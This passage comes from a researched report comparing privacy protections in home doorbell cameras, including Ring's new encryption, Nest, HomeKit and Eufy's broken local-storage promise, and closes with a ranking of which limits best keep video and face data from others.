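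Google's newer Nest cameras store the face library in their own memory, but Google can still read the video. Its Gemini models could not describe the video otherwise. The FBI recovered Nancy Guthrie's doorbell footage from data left in Google's systems.

| System | Who can open a stored clip | Where face recognition runs | On by default | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with TAKE | The owner, and Ring for 24 hours | Amazon's servers | Yes, once the rollout ends | No features, according to Ring |
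| Ring with end-to-end encryption | The owner | Nowhere | No | Shared Users, search, descriptions, cloud alerts, Familiar Faces |
| Newer Google Nest | The owner and Google | The camera | Yes for storage, no for faces | Nothing |
| Apple HomeKit Secure Video | The owner | A device in the home | Yes for encryption | Needs an Apple TV or HomePod and paid iCloud storage |

Apple's approach shows that a company can offer face recognition and end-to-end encryption together. It is less clear whether this approach would work for the written descriptions Apple added in June 2026, because describing a scene takes a much larger model than spotting a person.

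Processing faces at home protects the face library from the company, and from police or hackers who go through the company, but the camera's owner can still name a visitor's face and look up every visit.

Keeping data on the device could weaken a bystander's legal position. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of a biometric privacy suit over Apple's Face ID because users stored and controlled the face data on their own phones. If courts applied that reasoning to doorbells, a courier might have no claim against the manufacturer and would have to sue each household instead.

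### Local storage and the Eufy case

A camera with local storage saves its clips on a memory card or a hub in the house. Police need the owner's cooperation or a warrant for the home to get the footage, and a breach at the company exposes no recordings. However, a burglar could steal the hub, and the owner has complete control over the video.

Ring offers local storage through Ring Edge, but the Mozilla reviewer found no local storage on the Doorbell Pro itself, which can't be used without Ring's cloud.

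The best-known failure of a local-storage promise involved Eufy, a camera brand owned by the Chinese company Anker. Eufy had advertised that footage stayed in the home. In November 2022 the security researcher Paul Moore showed that his Eufy doorbell was uploading thumbnails, including images of faces, to a cloud server although he had not turned on cloud storage. He also reported that Eufy's system linked his face across two cameras on separate accounts. Eufy replied that it needed the thumbnails for phone notifications and would explain this more clearly.

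The technology site The Verge then watched live video from Eufy cameras in an ordinary media player, without logging in. The web address for each stream was based largely on the camera's serial number. Anker at first denied that this was possible. In early 2023 it admitted that its web portal had carried unencrypted streams, and promised to encrypt them and hire outside testers. In January 2025 New York's attorney general obtained $450,000 from three companies that sold Eufy cameras.

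Moore could catch Eufy because anyone with the right tools can watch what a device sends over their own network, and so can test a promise that data never leaves the house. Outsiders can't check what a company does on its own servers this way, so Ring's customers have to trust that it deletes their keys.

Server errors can also break the separation between accounts. In February 2024, after an outage, Wyze, another camera brand, showed about 13,000 customers thumbnails from other people's cameras, and about 1,500 of them tapped to enlarge one. End-to-end encryption would have kept those pictures unreadable on a stranger's phone.

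### Retention, zones and defaults

Short retention limits how much video a hacker, a suspicious partner or a police officer with a late warrant can obtain. A camera that saves 20 clips a day holds 1,200 at Ring's default of 60 days and 20 at the shortest setting of one day. Short retention does not affect copies that somebody has already downloaded or shared. TAKE instead limits the company's access after a day, while the owner keeps 60 days of video.

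Deletion can also take longer than the app suggests. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, said after the Guthrie kidnapping that Ring deletes footage in real time, but the Mozilla reviewer notes that Ring's privacy policy allows deleted recordings to stay on its systems for up to 72 hours.

A privacy zone is an area of the picture that the owner blacks out. Unlike motion zones, which control when a camera starts recording, it removes that part of the scene from the video. If the camera applies the mask before sending any video, neither the owner nor police can recover what was behind it. Privacy zones are therefore the one limit here that protects neighbours from the owner. In the Oxfordshire case, a mask over Mary Fairhurst's parking space would have resolved one of the judge's objections to her neighbour's cameras, but the microphones would still have recorded sound. The owner can also remove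 a zone at any time, and a neighbour can't tell from the pavement whether one is in place.

Leaving a feature off by default stops people from using it without thinking. Familiar Faces and end-to-end encryption are off by default, while Search Party and audio recording are on. According to the Mozilla reviewer, new owners also get a 30-day trial of Ring's AI features automatically, so a new doorbell starts sending footage for processing before its owner has decided to subscribe.

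Defaults matter because many people never change their settings, and a company can change the default. EFF asked Amazon to promise that Familiar Faces would always be off by default. Amazon replied only that customers "have control over whether they want to turn on familiar faces".

### Attackers using AI

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Its findings were about attacks in general, not those on home cameras.

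Criminals most often get into home cameras by guessing passwords, which is easy to automate. Ring's new encryption adds an obstacle beyond its second login step, because signing in to an account no longer gives access to the video. The attacker's phone also needs a key, which can come from one of the owner's devices, a backup or a 12-word recovery phrase. Under TAKE, someone who knows the password can also get the key by standing near a compatible camera, unless the owner has switched that option off. This would be easy for a former partner but difficult for a criminal abroad.

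Ring updates its cameras automatically, and the Mozilla reviewer objects that an owner can refuse an update only by taking the camera offline. But automatic updates let Ring fix a security flaw on millions of cameras without waiting for their owners, which matters more as attacks speed up.

### Whether privacy technology entrenches control

The power to update devices remotely is central to *The PET Paradox*, the study of Amazon's Sidewalk network. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), such as encryption, limit who can see data. Van Gend and colleagues argue that when a company controls the devices, PETs can protect users from some intrusions while making the company more powerful.

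The researchers' main evidence is Amazon's Sidewalk. Amazon encrypted and disguised the traffic passing through people's Ring and Echo devices, which let it make narrow privacy promises to the owners while turning the devices into a shared network. Other manufacturers that wanted to use the network had to adapt their hardware, software, factory lines and use of cloud services to Amazon's requirements. The researchers found 16 organisations that had adopted Sidewalk. They also cite Covid-19 contact-tracing systems. Google and Apple, whose software ran 99 percent of smartphones in the regions concerned, built a privacy-protecting design into their operating systems and so decided what data health authorities could receive.

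The argument fits TAKE in some respects. Ring writes the app, the camera's software and the server code, and it decides which features may use a key. Better encryption may make owners more willing to accept AI analysis, and it could make Ring more useful as an intermediary for police. If a warrant to Ring produces only files that police can't open, officers have more reason to ask owners, and Community Requests lets them ask a whole area at once through Ring's app.

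But TAKE and end-to-end encryption also reduce Ring's power. A company that can't open last month's clips can't search them for a new purpose or hand them to an agency. Google gave up a similar power when it moved people's location histories onto their phones and could no longer answer geofence warrants. And Eufy's customers were harmed because encryption was missing, not because the company used it cleverly.

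Amazon's history suggests that its control comes mainly from software updates. In late 2015 it used an operating system update to remove the option to encrypt Fire tablets. A spokeswoman said it was "a feature few customers were actually using", according to Fortune (2016). *Amazon to Restore Fire Encryption After Just One Day of Scrutiny* (Morris, 2016) reports that the change became widely known on a Thursday in March 2016 and that Amazon had promised to restore the option by Friday night. Customers got the encryption back because of bad publicity and had no other way to keep it. More recently, PPC Land notes, Meta ended end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages after May 8, 2026.

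The paradox therefore holds for Sidewalk, where encryption helped Amazon put people's devices to a new use. For home video, the evidence supports the weaker claim that encryption protects people from the company only while the company keeps providing it.

### How the limits rank

The ranking below depends on how much evidence shows that a limit stops somebody from getting video or face data, and how many kinds of people it stops.

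| Rank | Limit | Evidence that it works | Who can still use the video or face data | Can an update undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | End-to-end encryption | Held up against a legal demand at Signal; EFF approved Ring's first design | The owner, and anyone who gets a clip or key from the owner | Yes for new clips; for old ones only if the app gave up its keys |
| 2 | Local storage | Outsiders can check it, and caught Eufy breaking its promise | The owner, a thief, police with a warrant for the home | Yes |
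| 3 | TAKE | Ring's own description | The owner, and Ring for 24 hours | Yes, as above |
| 4 | Short retention | Deleted clips are usually gone, but Google recovered one | Anyone who acts in time or has a copy | Yes for clips not yet deleted |
| 5 | Face data kept on the device | Company documents | The owner and household | Yes |
| 6 | Privacy zones | No published test found, though a masked scene can't leak | Nobody, for the masked area, until the owner removes the mask | Yes for new clips |
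| 7 | Features off by default | Works until somebody turns the feature on | The owner, and the company where it does the processing | Yes |

Privacy zones would come first in a ranking for neighbours, if owners could be relied on to set them.

Under Ring's new system, only the owner's apps and browsers can restore Ring's cloud access to an end-to-end encrypted camera, and an activity log in the app records the change. Ring also writes those apps, so an update could in principle restore access without asking the owner. The log should then show the change to owners, though not to passers-by.
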